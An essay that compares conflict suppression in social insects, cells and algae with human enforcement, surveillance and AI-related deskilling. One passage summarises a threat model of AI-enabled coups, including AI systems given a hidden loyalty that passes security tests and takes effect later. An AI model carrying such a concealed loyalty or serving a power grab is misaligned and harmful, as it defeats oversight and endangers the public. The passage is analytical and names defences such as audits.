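Nearly every animal begins as a single cell, a stage biologists call a bottleneck. Suppose a tenth of the cells in a multicellular creature carry a mutation that makes them divide faster and do less for the body. If the creature reproduces by shedding clumps of 100 cells, almost every clump will contain between 4 and 16 mutants, which will gain at the expense of the other cells. If it reproduces through single cells, nine offspring in ten will have no mutants and the tenth will be made up entirely of them. Those mutants have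 no normal cells to exploit, and the body they form does badly. In terms of the Price equation, the bottleneck turns differences within groups into differences between groups.

In insect families, lifetime monogamy has an effect similar to that of clonality, though weaker, since it makes siblings as closely related to a worker as her own offspring. Bourke adds that this is equally true of all her sisters, so the workers have no conflict with each other over whether to help. It also stays true for as long as the queen lives, because a termite queen keeps her original partner, while queens of ants, bees and wasps mate only at the start of adult life.

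Mitochondria could compete too. When two sex cells fuse and both contribute mitochondria, the new cell contains two unrelated lineages, and any mitochondrion that gets more than its share into the next generation will spread even if it harms the cell. In most species only one parent passes on its mitochondria, which ends the competition between lineages. Ågren and colleagues count this as enforcement because their model suggests that it evolved to restrain selfish mitochondria. They find a hint of the same history in the single-celled green alga *Chlamydomonas reinhardtii*, in which one mating type passes on the mitochondria and the other passes on the chloroplasts, as if competition had been suppressed separately in each.

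Preventing one conflict can create another. If only mothers pass on mitochondria, those in males leave no descendants, and in several plants mitochondrial genes make the plant's male parts sterile. Nuclear genes that restore fertility then evolve. In the monkey flower *Mimulus guttatus*, these nuclear genes mask the conflict without ending it, so researchers rarely see male sterility in the wild, but it appears when they cross the plant with a related species.

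### Why so few honeybee workers lay eggs

Honeybee workers can still produce sons, and Ratnieks and Wenseleers, in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, worked out how many of them should lay eggs if nobody stopped them. Suppose that *e* workers lay eggs and do nothing else, while *w* workers do all the work. A worker who switches to laying has a chance of about 1/*e* of replacing an average male in the colony with a son of her own. She also deprives the colony of her labour, so it rears about 1/*w* fewer new queens and males. Switching pays as long as

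(1/*e*)(*rs* − *rm*) > (1/*w*)(*rf* + *rm*)

Here *rs* is a worker's relatedness to her own sons, *rm* is her relatedness to the average male that the colony rears, and *rf* is her relatedness to the sisters it rears as new queens. Workers should go on switching until the two sides are equal, at which point the share of workers that lay is

*e*/(*e* + *w*) = (*rs* − *rm*)/(*rf* + *rs*)

In all three values, shared genes are weighted by how much each sex contributes to later generations. In a large colony without policing, nearly all males would be workers' sons, which raises the weight of males. A son then has a value of 1, and a nephew has the same value as a sister. Both *rm* and *rf* therefore equal *r*, the relatedness among workers, and the formula simplifies to (1 − *r*)/(1 + *r*).

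| Males the queen mated with | Relatedness among workers | Share of workers that should lay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 14% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 33% |
| 10 | 0.3 | 54% |

(Sisters with the same father have a relatedness of 0.75 in these species because a male has only one set of genes and passes all of it to every daughter.)

A honeybee queen mates with about ten males, so roughly half of her workers should lay eggs. Between 0.01 and 0.1 per cent do in colonies with a queen, compared with around 40 per cent in colonies that have lost their queen, where policing stops.

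Ratnieks and Wenseleers describe 40 per cent as close to the predicted 54, but this comparison makes the theory look more accurate than it is. *Worker reproduction and policing in insect societies* (Wenseleers, Helanterä and colleagues, 2004) derives a separate formula for colonies without a queen. Such a colony rears no new queens, so laying by workers reduces only its output of males, and the predicted share of workers that lay is 1 − *r*, or 70 per cent for honeybees. The paper cites an observed figure of 36 per cent, about half the prediction. The model fits if laying workers do more damage than it assumes, so that a colony loses about a third of its output when a tenth of its workers lay. The formulas are therefore a rough guide. Still, kinship cannot explain why the share that lay rises from less than 0.1 per cent to 36 per cent once the queen has gone, since the workers are as closely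 related as before.

Before the queen's death, other workers were eating the eggs. Workers lay about 7 per cent of the male eggs in a honeybee colony, but only 0.1 per cent of the adult males are their sons, which implies that about 99 per cent of worker-laid eggs disappear. Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks (2004), in *When Resistance Is Useless*, asked how this changes a worker's incentive to lay in the first place. Let *P* be the share of worker-laid eggs that policing removes, *n* the number of workers, and *q* the number of male eggs the queen lays for each one that a laying worker lays. If no other worker is laying, a worker who starts will replace a fraction (1 − *P*)/*q* of the queen's sons with her own. Each replacement is worth ¼ to her, because a son counts as ½ and a brother as ¼. By not working, she costs the colony 1/*n* of its males and new queens, which count as ¼ and *r*. Laying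 does not pay if

(1 − *P*)/(4*q*) < (¼ + *r*)/*n*

For a honeybee colony with 35,000 workers, *q* = 25 and *r* = 0.3, this requires policing to remove more than 99.8 per cent of worker-laid eggs. For a hornet colony with 400 workers, 97.7 per cent is enough. One idle worker harms a larger colony less, so policing there has to be closer to perfect. Honeybee policing falls slightly short of the threshold, and perhaps 4 to 35 workers lay eggs in a colony of 35,000.

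Wenseleers and colleagues call this restraint acquiescence. The workers have functional ovaries and nobody prevents them from laying eggs, but enforcement is so effective that laying rarely benefits them.

### Who gains from policing

If policing causes restraint, workers should lay fewer eggs in species that police more. Ratnieks and Wenseleers tested this in nine wasp species and the honeybee. Policing removed about 41 per cent of worker-laid eggs in a paper wasp, *Polistes chinensis*, and practically all of them in the common wasp. The effectiveness of policing had a correlation of −0.94 with the share of workers that laid eggs, and the pattern held after accounting for similarities between related species.

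In the same data, among colonies with a queen, more workers laid eggs in species whose workers were more closely related (a correlation of 0.82). Hamilton's rule would predict more restraint among closer kin, which is what colonies without a queen showed. Ten species is a small sample, but the reversal is what we would expect if low relatedness gives workers a reason to police one another.

Whether insect workers police each other, by eating eggs that other workers lay, depends partly on how many males the queen mated with. A worker's relatedness is 0.25 to a brother, 0.375 to a full sister's son and 0.125 to a half-sister's son. If the queen mated once, the workers are all full sisters, and a worker does better genetically when her sisters' sons survive than when her brothers do. If the queen mated with ten males, a worker's average relatedness to her nephews is only 0.15, so she gains by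 eating her sisters' eggs and leaving her mother's. In the wasp *Dolichovespula saxonica*, workers police only in colonies whose queen has mated with several males.

Hammond and Keller (2004), in *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*, doubted that relatedness was the main reason for policing. They collected genetic data on 50 species of ants, bees and wasps and found that relatedness did not predict who produced the males. In 43 species, workers were more closely related to workers' sons than to the queen's, yet in 30 of those, workers produced less than a tenth of the males. Hammond and Keller think that workers police mainly because unchecked laying makes the colony less productive. Ratnieks and Wenseleers answered with data on 90 species, in which workers' sons made up 0.14 per cent of males where relatedness favours policing and 14 per cent where it does not. That is a big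 difference, but workers' sons were a small minority even where relatedness does not favour policing. Both explanations are probably right, and the productivity explanation is needed for hornets, whose workers police even though the queen usually mates only once.

A queen can also gain from suppressing her workers when the colony as a whole loses by it. Olejarz, Veller and Nowak (2017), in *The evolution of queen control over worker reproduction in the social Hymenoptera*, modelled a mutation that makes a queen suppress her workers' egg-laying and raises her share of the males from *p* to *p*′. The mutation spreads if the colony's new output, as a fraction of its old output, exceeds

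1 − (*p*′ − *p*)/(2 + *p* + *p*′)

If the queen goes from producing half the males to producing all of them, her control can spread even if it makes the colony up to 14 per cent less productive (a relative productivity of 0.857).

### Control through feeding

Conflict over reproduction begins before a bee reaches adulthood. Any female honeybee larva could become a queen, and her diet determines whether she does. Adult workers rear a few larvae on royal jelly in large special cells and feed the rest so little that they can only become workers. About 1 larva in 10,000 becomes a queen. If the larvae could choose, the expected share of queens would be (1 − *rf*)/(1 + *rm*), which is 56 per cent when *rf* is 0.3 and *rm* is 0.25.

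In the stingless bee *Melipona*, adults cannot control which larvae become queens. Queens and workers are the same size and grow up in identical closed cells, each stocked in advance with all the food the larva will need. As inclusive fitness theory predicts, far too many larvae become queens. Older models predicted that 14 to 20 per cent of females would do so, but *Toward greater realism in inclusive fitness models* (Ferreira, Alves and colleagues, 2024) reports an average of 8.4 per cent across eight species. The older models assumed that a colony could still produce some swarms unless every female became a queen. The 2024 paper accounts for the need to replace dying workers, which means a colony stops producing swarms once about 45 per cent of its females become queens. Because extra queens reduce swarming more steeply in this model, the predicted share falls to about 10 per cent.

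*Melipona* workers kill or chase out most of the surplus queens soon after they emerge. By then the colony has already used resources to rear them. The killing does not deter larvae from becoming queens, because a few of the surplus queens still inherit a colony.

Control through feeding is harder to escape than egg-eating, because an underfed larva cannot become a queen later, whereas a worker that loses an egg can lay another. But Ratnieks and Wenseleers describe ways around both. In the stingless bee *Schwarziana quadripunctata*, some larvae in worker cells develop into miniature queens, which make up 86 per cent of the queens reared but head only 22 per cent of colonies. Some Cape honeybee workers lay eggs that other workers fail to remove, possibly because the eggs smell like a queen's. Workers of two Asian honeybees lay in unrelated colonies that have lost their queen and stopped policing,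 and bumblebee workers sometimes kill their mother. According to Ågren and colleagues, honeybee lineages that escape policing can make colonies collapse and have devastated apiaries.

### Help that becomes voluntary

A worker that acquiesces still has an interest in escaping, as the Cape honeybee shows. *Eusociality through conflict dissolution* (González-Forero and Peña, 2021) models how that interest could disappear and help that began under pressure could become voluntary.

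Suppose a daughter who stays to help gives up her own chance to found a nest, and her help lets her mother raise 1.5 additional daughters who will found nests. The mother is equally related to all her daughters, so she gains 1.5 and loses 1. The helper's relatedness is 1 to herself and 0.5 to each sister, so she gains 0.75 and loses 1, and would do better to resist. Mother and daughter disagree whenever the number of extra sisters is between 1 and 2.

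While the daughters evolve resistance, the mother can evolve to use their help. Laying more eggs would normally shorten her life or leave her young less well cared for, but helpers reduce these effects. If each helper now makes 2.5 additional sisters possible, the helper gets 1.25 in exchange for 1. Resistance no longer benefits the helper, so selection removes it. The mother has meanwhile become so specialised in laying that she depends on her helpers.

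The outcome depends on how quickly the mother's fertility evolves relative to resistance to helping. In the version of the model where her fertility cannot evolve, resistance can spread until helping disappears. González-Forero and Peña think that helpers ease the mother's burden in most eusocial species, so the mechanism could be common. Whether helping began under pressure from mothers is less clear. Ratnieks and Wenseleers looked for evidence that mothers in simple insect societies had forced daughters to help by underfeeding them, and found little.

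Olejarz and colleagues suggest a way to tell coercion from agreement. Many queens give off chemicals that stop workers from laying eggs. Suppose a mutation made some workers immune to the chemical. If the mutation would spread, the queen was coercing the workers. If it would die out, the chemical was only a signal that a fertile queen was present, and not laying was in the workers' own interest.

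People may stop resisting an arrangement because it has become better for them, as in the model of helpful daughters, or because resistance has become hopeless, as with egg-laying honeybees. So people's compliance with an AI system at work does not show whether it is good for them. It would help to know what they would do if they could refuse without losing anything.

### Cancer as failed suppression

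A bottleneck removes conflict only at the start of a life. As the body grows, its cells accumulate copying errors, some of which can start a cancer. Almost all tumours die with the animal, so their genes gain no lasting advantage, but this does not slow their growth.

Ågren and colleagues list several defences against cancer. A cell with damaged DNA may kill itself or mature into a type that no longer divides. Its neighbours may push it out of the tissue, or the immune system may destroy it. Humans have a single copy of TP53, a gene that suppresses tumours, while elephants have several. Elephant cells kill themselves much more readily when their DNA is damaged, which may be why elephants die of cancer less often than humans do, despite their size. Cells can police themselves more drastically than any honeybee worker does because the healthy cells that benefit carry almost exactly the same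 genes.

Bertolaso and Dieli (2017), in *Cancer and intercellular cooperation*, credit the body's defences against cancer for the fact that people get the disease less than once in a lifetime on average, although trillions of their cells could start it. They question whether a tumour is best understood as a set of mutant cells that have escaped control. The gene networks that govern growth often cancel out the advantage a single mutation would give, some stages of cancer have little to do with genetic change, and cancerous cells may sometimes return to normal. They therefore take seriously the idea that cancer can start when the surrounding tissue stops giving cells the signals that normally keep them in order. Cancer would then still be a failure of suppression, but the failure may lie in the tissue as much as in the cell.

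### Whether conflict mattered at the start

Biologists disagree about whether transitions required conflict to be controlled or began without it. The evolutionary biologist Jacobus Boomsma argued in a 2022 book, *Domains and Major Transitions of Social Evolution*, that conflict hardly mattered. In his view, transitions begin only in closed groups, which are founded by a pair that stays monogamous and take in no new genes afterward. Helpers in these groups have no genetic reason to resist helping. If helping is consistently slightly more productive than breeding, a whole generation of helpers becomes permanently committed to the role, a step called somatization. In his account, policing came later and only refined an organism that already existed.

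Bourke agrees with Boomsma about bodies, but adds that these could start without conflict only because earlier evolution had dealt with selfish genes and competing mitochondria. For insects, he thinks Boomsma has considered only one of the three decisions a future worker faces.

| Decision | What the worker compares | Conflict with others |
|---|---|---|
| Stay and help, or leave and breed | Siblings (0.5) with offspring (0.5) | None |
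| Grow up as a worker or as a queen | Nieces and nephews (0.25 to 0.375) with offspring (0.5) | Yes, because the colony needs only so many queens |
| Lose or keep the ability to replace the queen | Siblings (0.5) with offspring (0.5) | Yes, because the queen would get grandchildren in place of offspring, and the other workers nieces and nephews in place of siblings |

In the first colonies, a worker would have had good reason to keep her ability to mate, because colonies were small, queens did not live especially long, and she had few rivals to succeed the queen. Anatomical evidence gives Bourke's view some support. Workers in bumblebees and in the wasp family that includes hornets still have the organ in which mated females store sperm, and ants whose workers have lost their ovaries are rare and scattered across the family tree. Workers' loss of reproductive capacity therefore looks more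 like a series of steps than a single commitment.

Boomsma can answer that workers have any chance to replace the queen only in an open society, whose members mate with outsiders. He holds that no species with true castes descends from such a society. Bourke grants that evolutionary trees give this some support, but replies that it is not settled and that colonies destroyed by conflict would have left no trace in those trees.

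Bourke has the stronger case on caste, since larvae and adults have conflicting interests over it even in a closed family, although adults who control the food may prevent any visible conflict. Whether workers once competed to replace the queen depends on how the ancestors of these insects mated, which remains unknown. The dispute hardly affects the comparison with people, because human societies are open and their members are mostly unrelated. On either view, they lack the conditions that let some transitions begin without conflict.

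### Soldiers, police and AI

Human societies police their members. Ratnieks and Wenseleers note that coercion usually makes relatives in insect colonies less equal but often makes dealings between unrelated people fairer. In a comparison of 15 small-scale societies, people cooperated more where they punished uncooperative members more. Ordinary members of the group often do the punishing, as individuals do in most laboratory experiments, but *A Test of Evolutionary Policing Theory with Data from Human Societies* points out that policing institutions work differently.

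Mohlin, Rigos and Weidenholzer (2023), in *Emergence of specialized third-party enforcement*, observe that institutional enforcers who are strong enough to punish cheats may also be strong enough to rob the people they protect. In their model, enforcers keep each other honest through a reputation system, punishing colleagues who fail to do their job. This requires several enforcers who can observe and act against one another.

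Rulers are also limited by their need for soldiers, police and officials, who have been able to refuse orders. In Leipzig in October 1989, the East German security forces let some 70,000 demonstrators pass. In Moscow in August 1991, members of an elite unit refused to storm the parliament building for the leaders of a coup, and the coup collapsed. One refusal is not enough. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian declined to lead his troops against the protesters, but other commanders went ahead. Refusal limits a ruler when many enforcers have more in common with the people they are ordered to suppress than with the ruler. Workers of the wasp *Dolichovespula saxonica* similarly stop policing when they have nothing to gain from it.

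Among social insects, queens police their workers' eggs mainly in species with small colonies. A honeybee queen could not inspect the work of 35,000 daughters, and in her colony the workers do the policing. A human ruler likewise needs thousands of helpers to watch millions of people. AI could reduce that need, because software can compare faces, read messages and flag suspects at a scale that used to require a large secret police.

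The best evidence that facial recognition already has political effects comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao et al., 2023) matched records of local unrest with government contracts for the technology. Local authorities bought more of it after unrest, and unrest then declined. Good weather usually brings more people out to protest, but it did so less in places that had already bought more facial recognition, which helps separate the technology's effect from other causes. This is good evidence that facial recognition suppresses protest, but it comes from a single country with a strong police force, and officers still had to make the arrests.

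Surveillance can make people acquiesce even when it is far less thorough than egg-eating among honeybees, because people can be punished more severely. A honeybee whose egg is eaten usually loses little more than the egg, whereas a protester can lose her job or her freedom. If she values success at *g* and would lose *L* if punished, then, leaving aside protest on principle, protesting is worthwhile only if her chance of being caught is below *g*/(*g* + *L*). When punishment is nine times as bad as success is good, a 10 per cent chance is enough to deter her. A modest improvement in detection can therefore silence many people in a country with harsh penalties but very few where protest is legal.

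Facial recognition makes enforcers more effective, but it does not replace them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, consider what would happen if AI did. They describe three dangers:

- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to them personally, so they would no longer need anybody's cooperation to seize power.
- Someone who builds such systems could give them a hidden loyalty that passes security tests and takes effect later.
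- A few people with exclusive access to the most capable AI could use it for strategy, weapons design and hacking.

No coup of this kind has happened. The first scenario also depends on machines that can do the physical work of soldiers, guards and police, which are much harder to build than software that recognises faces. But even a partly automated army could weaken the check, because a ruler who needs 2,000 loyal people instead of 50,000 can choose them more carefully and pay them better.

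Employers have less power than rulers, but they too depend on people who can refuse, and they are adopting similar tools faster. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) reports an OECD survey of more than 6,000 firms in six countries about software that instructs, monitors or evaluates workers. About 90 per cent of the American firms used at least one such tool, compared with 79 per cent in the four European countries and 40 per cent in Japan. Many of these tools are simple and contain no AI, and the survey did not test whether they make workers less willing to strike or complain. Over a quarter of managers worried that nobody was clearly accountable when the software made a wrong decision. Software that reports every breach of a rule to head office also takes away a supervisor's discretion to overlook breaches when they think the rule is unfair.

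Acquiescence under AI surveillance parallels acquiescence in bees. In both, effective enforcement makes defiance not worthwhile, so individuals stop attempting it and lose influence they would otherwise have had. People adjust within weeks and bees over many generations, but both can regain that influence. Honeybee workers start laying eggs when their queen dies, and crowds have returned to the streets within days of police becoming unwilling to act against them.

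Replacing human enforcers with AI only partly resembles policing in insect colonies. An AI system that polices millions of people for one ruler is like a queen who polices her workers, but on a larger scale than any queen does. Policing insects, however, always have a stake in the outcome, because their relatives' survival depends on it. Biology therefore offers little guidance on how stable enforcement would be when the enforcers have no such stake.

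AI enforcers could in principle refuse as well. Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against using AI to seize power, independent audits for hidden loyalties, and access to the best systems for more than one branch of government. Developers could also train military systems to reject illegal orders. Soldiers decide more or less separately, so a commander cannot be sure how many will obey. But machines that run the same model will nearly all obey or nearly all refuse, and whoever trained the model may know in advance which it will be.

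## How division of labour simplifies components

Components that have stopped competing may still be able to live alone. *Gonium*, a green alga, grows as a small colony of cells that all descend from one cell. The cells have little reason to compete, yet each still swims and divides. In its larger relative *Volvox carteri*, about 2,000 cells swim but never divide, so they leave no offspring. The few cells that do divide never swim, and would sink without the others.

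Division of labour can therefore make components dependent even where there is no conflict to suppress. There is also some evidence that specialised components become internally simpler. The closest parallel in people's use of AI is that they lose the skills needed for tasks they leave to it.

### A model with two cells

Richard Michod, the biologist associated with the idea of decoupled fitness, also built a simple model of why cells specialise. In Michod (2006), *The group covariance effect and fitness trade-offs during evolutionary transitions in individuality*, each cell contributes an amount *v* to survival and an amount *b* to reproduction. A cell that survives without reproducing leaves no descendants, and neither does one that would reproduce but dies first, so the fitness of a cell living alone is the product *vb*. In a group, the cells first pool their contributions. For two cells,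 group fitness is

*W* = (*v*₁ + *v*₂)(*b*₁ + *b*₂)

| Pair of cells | Total survival | Total reproduction | Fitness of the group | Fitness of each cell alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two generalists, 0.4 at each task | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Two specialists, 1 at one task and 0 at the other | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Two generalists, 0.6 at each task | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.44 | 0.36 |

Two specialists do better together than two generalists at 0.4, because each supplies what the other lacks. Alone, either specialist would have a fitness of 0, compared with 0.16 for a generalist. Selection on groups can therefore favour cells that could not succeed by themselves.

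Michod averages the cells' contributions instead of adding them. For two cells, this divides the group's fitness by four but does not change which pair has the higher fitness. With averages, group fitness equals the average fitness of the cells minus the covariance between *v* and *b*. For the two specialists, the average cell fitness is 0 and the covariance is −0.25, so the group's fitness is 0.25, all of which comes from the cells being good at different things.

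If each generalist does both jobs at 0.6 of a specialist's level, a pair of generalists beats a pair of specialists by 1.44 to 1. At 0.5 the pairs tie, so specialisation is an advantage in this model only if a cell that does both jobs achieves less than half of what a specialist does at each. Biologists call a trade-off convex if it puts generalists at a disadvantage in this way, and concave if it favours them.

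*Volvox* and its relatives show where such a penalty could come from. Their cells cannot divide while they have flagella, the whip-like threads they swim with. The single-celled alga *Chlamydomonas* alternates between the two, swimming while it grows and absorbing its flagella before it divides. *Group Transformation* (Doulcier, Hammerschmidt and Bourrat, 2022) argues that alternating works less well in a large colony because reproductive cells there have to grow large. This makes the colony heavier and more likely to sink, so it must invest in reproduction for some time before it gets any offspring.

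Suppose the first 30 per cent of a cell's effort towards reproduction produces nothing, and its contribution then rises steadily to 1 at full effort. A cell that splits its effort evenly contributes 0.5 to survival but only 0.29 to reproduction. Two identical generalists do best when each puts 65 per cent of its effort into reproduction, which gives the group a fitness of 0.7, whereas two specialists still reach 1.

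The living algae fit this explanation. Colonies of 8 to 32 cells have no division of labour, those of 64 to 128 cells have some, and in *Volvox*, with 500 to 50,000 cells, it is complete. The cells of a colony are clones at every size, so high relatedness alone doesn't produce specialists.

Predators can quickly create a convex trade-off between survival and reproduction. *The evolution of convex trade-offs enables the transition towards multicellularity* describes an experiment in which researchers kept ten lines of the alga *Chlamydomonas* with rotifers, tiny animals that eat them. Within 500 generations, the algae had evolved to grow in groups and had a convex trade-off. This supports the first half of the theory but leaves open whether specialised cells would follow.

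### Specialisation without a penalty on generalists

Division of labour can evolve without a convex trade-off. Yanni, Jacobeen and colleagues (2020), in *Topological constraints in early multicellularity favor reproductive division of labor*, changed one of Michod's assumptions. In their model, cells can share what they contribute to survival, such as food, but each cell must do its own dividing. It then matters which cells are connected to each other.

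In a ring of four cells, suppose each cell divides its survival contribution equally among itself and its two neighbours. If all four are generalists, each putting 0.5 into survival and 0.5 into reproduction, the group's fitness is 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1. If helpers and reproducers alternate around the ring instead, each reproducer receives a third of a unit of survival from each neighbour, so the group's fitness is 2 × 2/3 = 4/3. Specialisation gives this group higher fitness even though the trade-off between survival and reproduction is linear, and in this ring it also does so when the trade-off is slightly concave.

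If all four cells were connected, the advantage would disappear. Each helper would give a quarter of its output to each cell, so half would go to the helpers, which have no use for it. In the ring, only a third is wasted. Many early multicellular organisms probably grew as filaments or branches in which cells had few neighbours, so Yanni and colleagues think specialisation could have evolved more easily than biologists had assumed.

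Cooper, Frost and colleagues (2021), in *The evolution of division of labour in structured and unstructured groups*, accept the result but point out that the cells in the ring have to alternate, so their roles must be coordinated. If every cell picked its role by tossing a coin, the expected fitness of the ring would be 2/3, compared with 1 for generalists. In the cases they modelled, cells that specialised at random outdid generalists only when the returns from specialising accelerated. Signals between cells would have had to evolve before the division of labour or together with it. This makes the ring a less likely starting point for division of labour, though it could still explain how specialisation went further once cells could signal.

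Michod's own model is also limited because it ignores the positions of cells within a group. Doulcier and colleagues give the counterexample of *Anabaena*, a bacterium that grows in filaments. Some of its cells capture nitrogen for the others and can no longer divide. They sit 10 to 15 cells apart so that every neighbour gets enough. Michod's model also assumes that selection has already found the best contribution for each cell, which real cells may never reach.

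The zeros in the table are better read as predictions of how a specialist would do if removed from the group. Read that way, they measure lost autonomy fairly directly. Doulcier and colleagues point out that cells whose fitness really was zero would be dead, so the zeros do not mean what the idea of decoupling implies, that a specialist's fitness has passed to the group.

### Whether components become simpler

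The biologist Daniel McShea predicted that a specialist would usually be simpler than a generalist, because a cell in a body no longer needs the equipment for jobs that other cells do. Human red blood cells are an extreme case, having lost their nucleus and all their other internal structures.

In *A complexity drain on cells in the evolution of multicellularity*, McShea (2002) tested the prediction by comparing the number of types of parts in the cells of animals and land plants with the number in protists, which are single-celled eukaryotes. His later review, *Three Trends in the History of Life* (2015), gives the averages, including those for the closest relatives of animals (choanoflagellates) and of land plants (green algae called chlorophytes).

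| Cells | Number in the sample | Average number of part types beyond a standard set |
|---|---|---|
| Free-living protists | 26 | 5.54 |
| Choanoflagellates | 5 | 4.60 |
| Animal cells | 30 | 2.77 |
| Chlorophytes | 10 | 3.90 |
| Land plant cells | 18 | 2.44 |

Animal cells had half as many of these parts as protists, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The total number of parts differs by a smaller proportion because McShea assumed every cell had a standard set, including mitochondria, unless a part was reported missing. He worked from published electron micrographs and written descriptions, which leave out many parts. Biologists may also describe a protist more thoroughly than a muscle cell because the protist is a whole organism, and that would exaggerate the gap.

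The result also depends a little on what counts as a part. The table uses McShea's broadest definition, which includes doubtful cases. Under his narrowest definition, which includes only parts that float freely in the cell, animal cells averaged 0.36 and choanoflagellates 0, the reverse of the prediction. Animal and plant cells were simpler in all the other comparisons, so the general pattern is fairly reliable.

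Animal bodies became more complicated as their cells became simpler. The cells lost parts, while the number of cell types rose from about 10 in sponges to around 200 in humans.

The evidence for insects is thinner, and McShea himself calls it more anecdotal. He and Carl Anderson reviewed research on ants in 2001 and concluded that workers tend to be simpler in species with large, complex colonies. These workers are smaller, which is easy to measure but doesn't show that they are simpler. In his 2015 review, McShea says they also have fewer kinds of behaviour, but his source is a personal communication from Anderson. He has a more direct measurement for bryozoans, small sea animals that live in colonies. In colonies whose members differ more from each other, each member has fewer types of parts on average.

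Scott's *Ants Make Individuals Weaker to Build Bigger Societies* describes a much larger, later study, in which Arthur Matte, Evan Economo and their colleagues took three-dimensional X-ray scans of more than 500 ant species. The cuticle, an ant's outer armour, made up between 6 and 35 per cent of body volume. After accounting for how the species were related, the researchers found that those with proportionally less cuticle tended to have much larger colonies. A worker with thinner armour takes fewer resources to produce and depends more on nestmates for defence and protection from disease, but she may have just as many parts. We can't tell from this comparison whether thinner armour made larger colonies possible or the other way round.

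### Economy or control

McShea's explanation for the loss of parts is that they require energy and materials, so once a cell has no use for one, selection favours cells that don't build it. He finds this plausible but admits there is no positive evidence for it.

Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024) give a different reason in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, and they are mainly interested in how groups of AI agents could keep producing new ideas. They argue that a component's intelligence is both useful and dangerous to the whole, because a capable component can find ways to serve itself. They cite cancer cells and egg-laying workers as lower-level innovations that force the whole to spend resources on policing. Simpler components are easier to control, so a whole that can regulate its components will tend to end up with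 simple ones.

The castes of eusocial insects have reduced brains. Among social mammals, species that live in groups of closer relatives divide labour more and help more with the young. They also show less aggression, form fewer coalitions and have smaller brains. Domesticated mammals are likewise friendlier than their wild ancestors and have smaller brains.

These facts fit both control and economy, because brains use a lot of energy and an animal that needs less brain saves energy by having a smaller one. The two explanations predict different things for parts that use little energy but could harm the group. If control were the main reason for simplification, workers should lose their ovaries early. But honeybee workers still have functional ovaries, and the colony spends effort policing their eggs. This counts against control as a general explanation, although control could still matter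 in particular cases.

Control is easier to document among people. The sociologist Harry Braverman argued in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) that managers broke skilled trades into simple tasks partly to take control of the work away from those who understood it. Critics replied that many other jobs became more skilled over the same period. An employer could use AI in the way Braverman described, by having software make the decisions and staff carry them out. Such staff would be easy to replace and have little bargaining power. But the employer would lose the people most likely to notice when the software was wrong.

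Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues treat human culture as an exception to the trend towards simple components. People belong to several overlapping groups and can leave them, and language lets a society coordinate specialists without reducing their general abilities. They think this is why human societies keep innovating, whereas a fully integrated superorganism might stop. The exception depends on people continuing to learn and use those abilities.

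### Skill with and without AI

To find out whether AI assistance reduces people's skill, researchers have to test them after taking the AI away, because better results with the AI may come from the AI itself.

The best-known study of this kind concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel that could turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) used data from four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark suspicious spots on the screen. Doctors then used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma (the usual kind of precancerous growth) in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent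 of 648 patients after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, so the study suggests that even experts can lose skill within months. They may have come to rely on the AI to direct their attention and looked less carefully when it was off.

But the doctors were not randomly assigned to use AI, and there was no comparison group of doctors who never used it. The centres also did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, up from 795 in the first, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, a smaller share than they had found unaided a few months earlier. Such tools generally increase detection in randomised trials, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The researchers adjusted for age and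 sex, but that would not remove every such difference. A loss of skill is a reasonable reading of the data, but the effect could easily be smaller in a study with a control group.

An experiment with a stronger design tested instead whether people learn less when AI helps them from the start. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 mostly junior software engineers write programs with a Python library that was new to them. A random half could use an AI assistant, and everyone then took a quiz without it. The AI group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent, with the widest gap on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group finished the programming only about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could have been chance.

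Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Participants who asked it about concepts, or had it explain the code it wrote, averaged 65 per cent or more, while those who left the writing or debugging to it averaged below 40. But participants chose their own way of working, so the more motivated ones may have asked more questions and would have scored well anyway. The sample was also small, and the quiz came straight after the task. The study can't show whether the gap would last over months of work, or whether knowing this library will matter much to engineers whose tools can write code for it.

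*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment that did vary how the AI behaved. Nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with a version designed to give hints without revealing the answer, or, in the control group, with only their books and notes. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent, but its users then did 17 per cent worse than the control group on an exam without AI. The version that gave hints raised practice scores by 127 per cent, and its users did about as well as the control group on the exam.

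In other settings, AI has left people better at working without it. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents whose company gradually introduced AI software that suggested replies. The agents resolved about 15 per cent more problems per hour, with the largest gains among the least experienced. When the software was down, agents who had already used it still worked faster than before they had it, which suggests they had learned from its suggestions. These drew on the conversations of the company's best agents, so novices were in effect seeing good examples while they worked.

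In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used an AI program to rate 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play had changed little for decades, then rose markedly after AlphaGo beat a leading professional in 2016. Players also began to make more moves that nobody had tried before. They compete without AI, so the improvement is their own, although some of it could come from memorising the AI's openings. Competing without AI also gave them a strong reason to study its moves.

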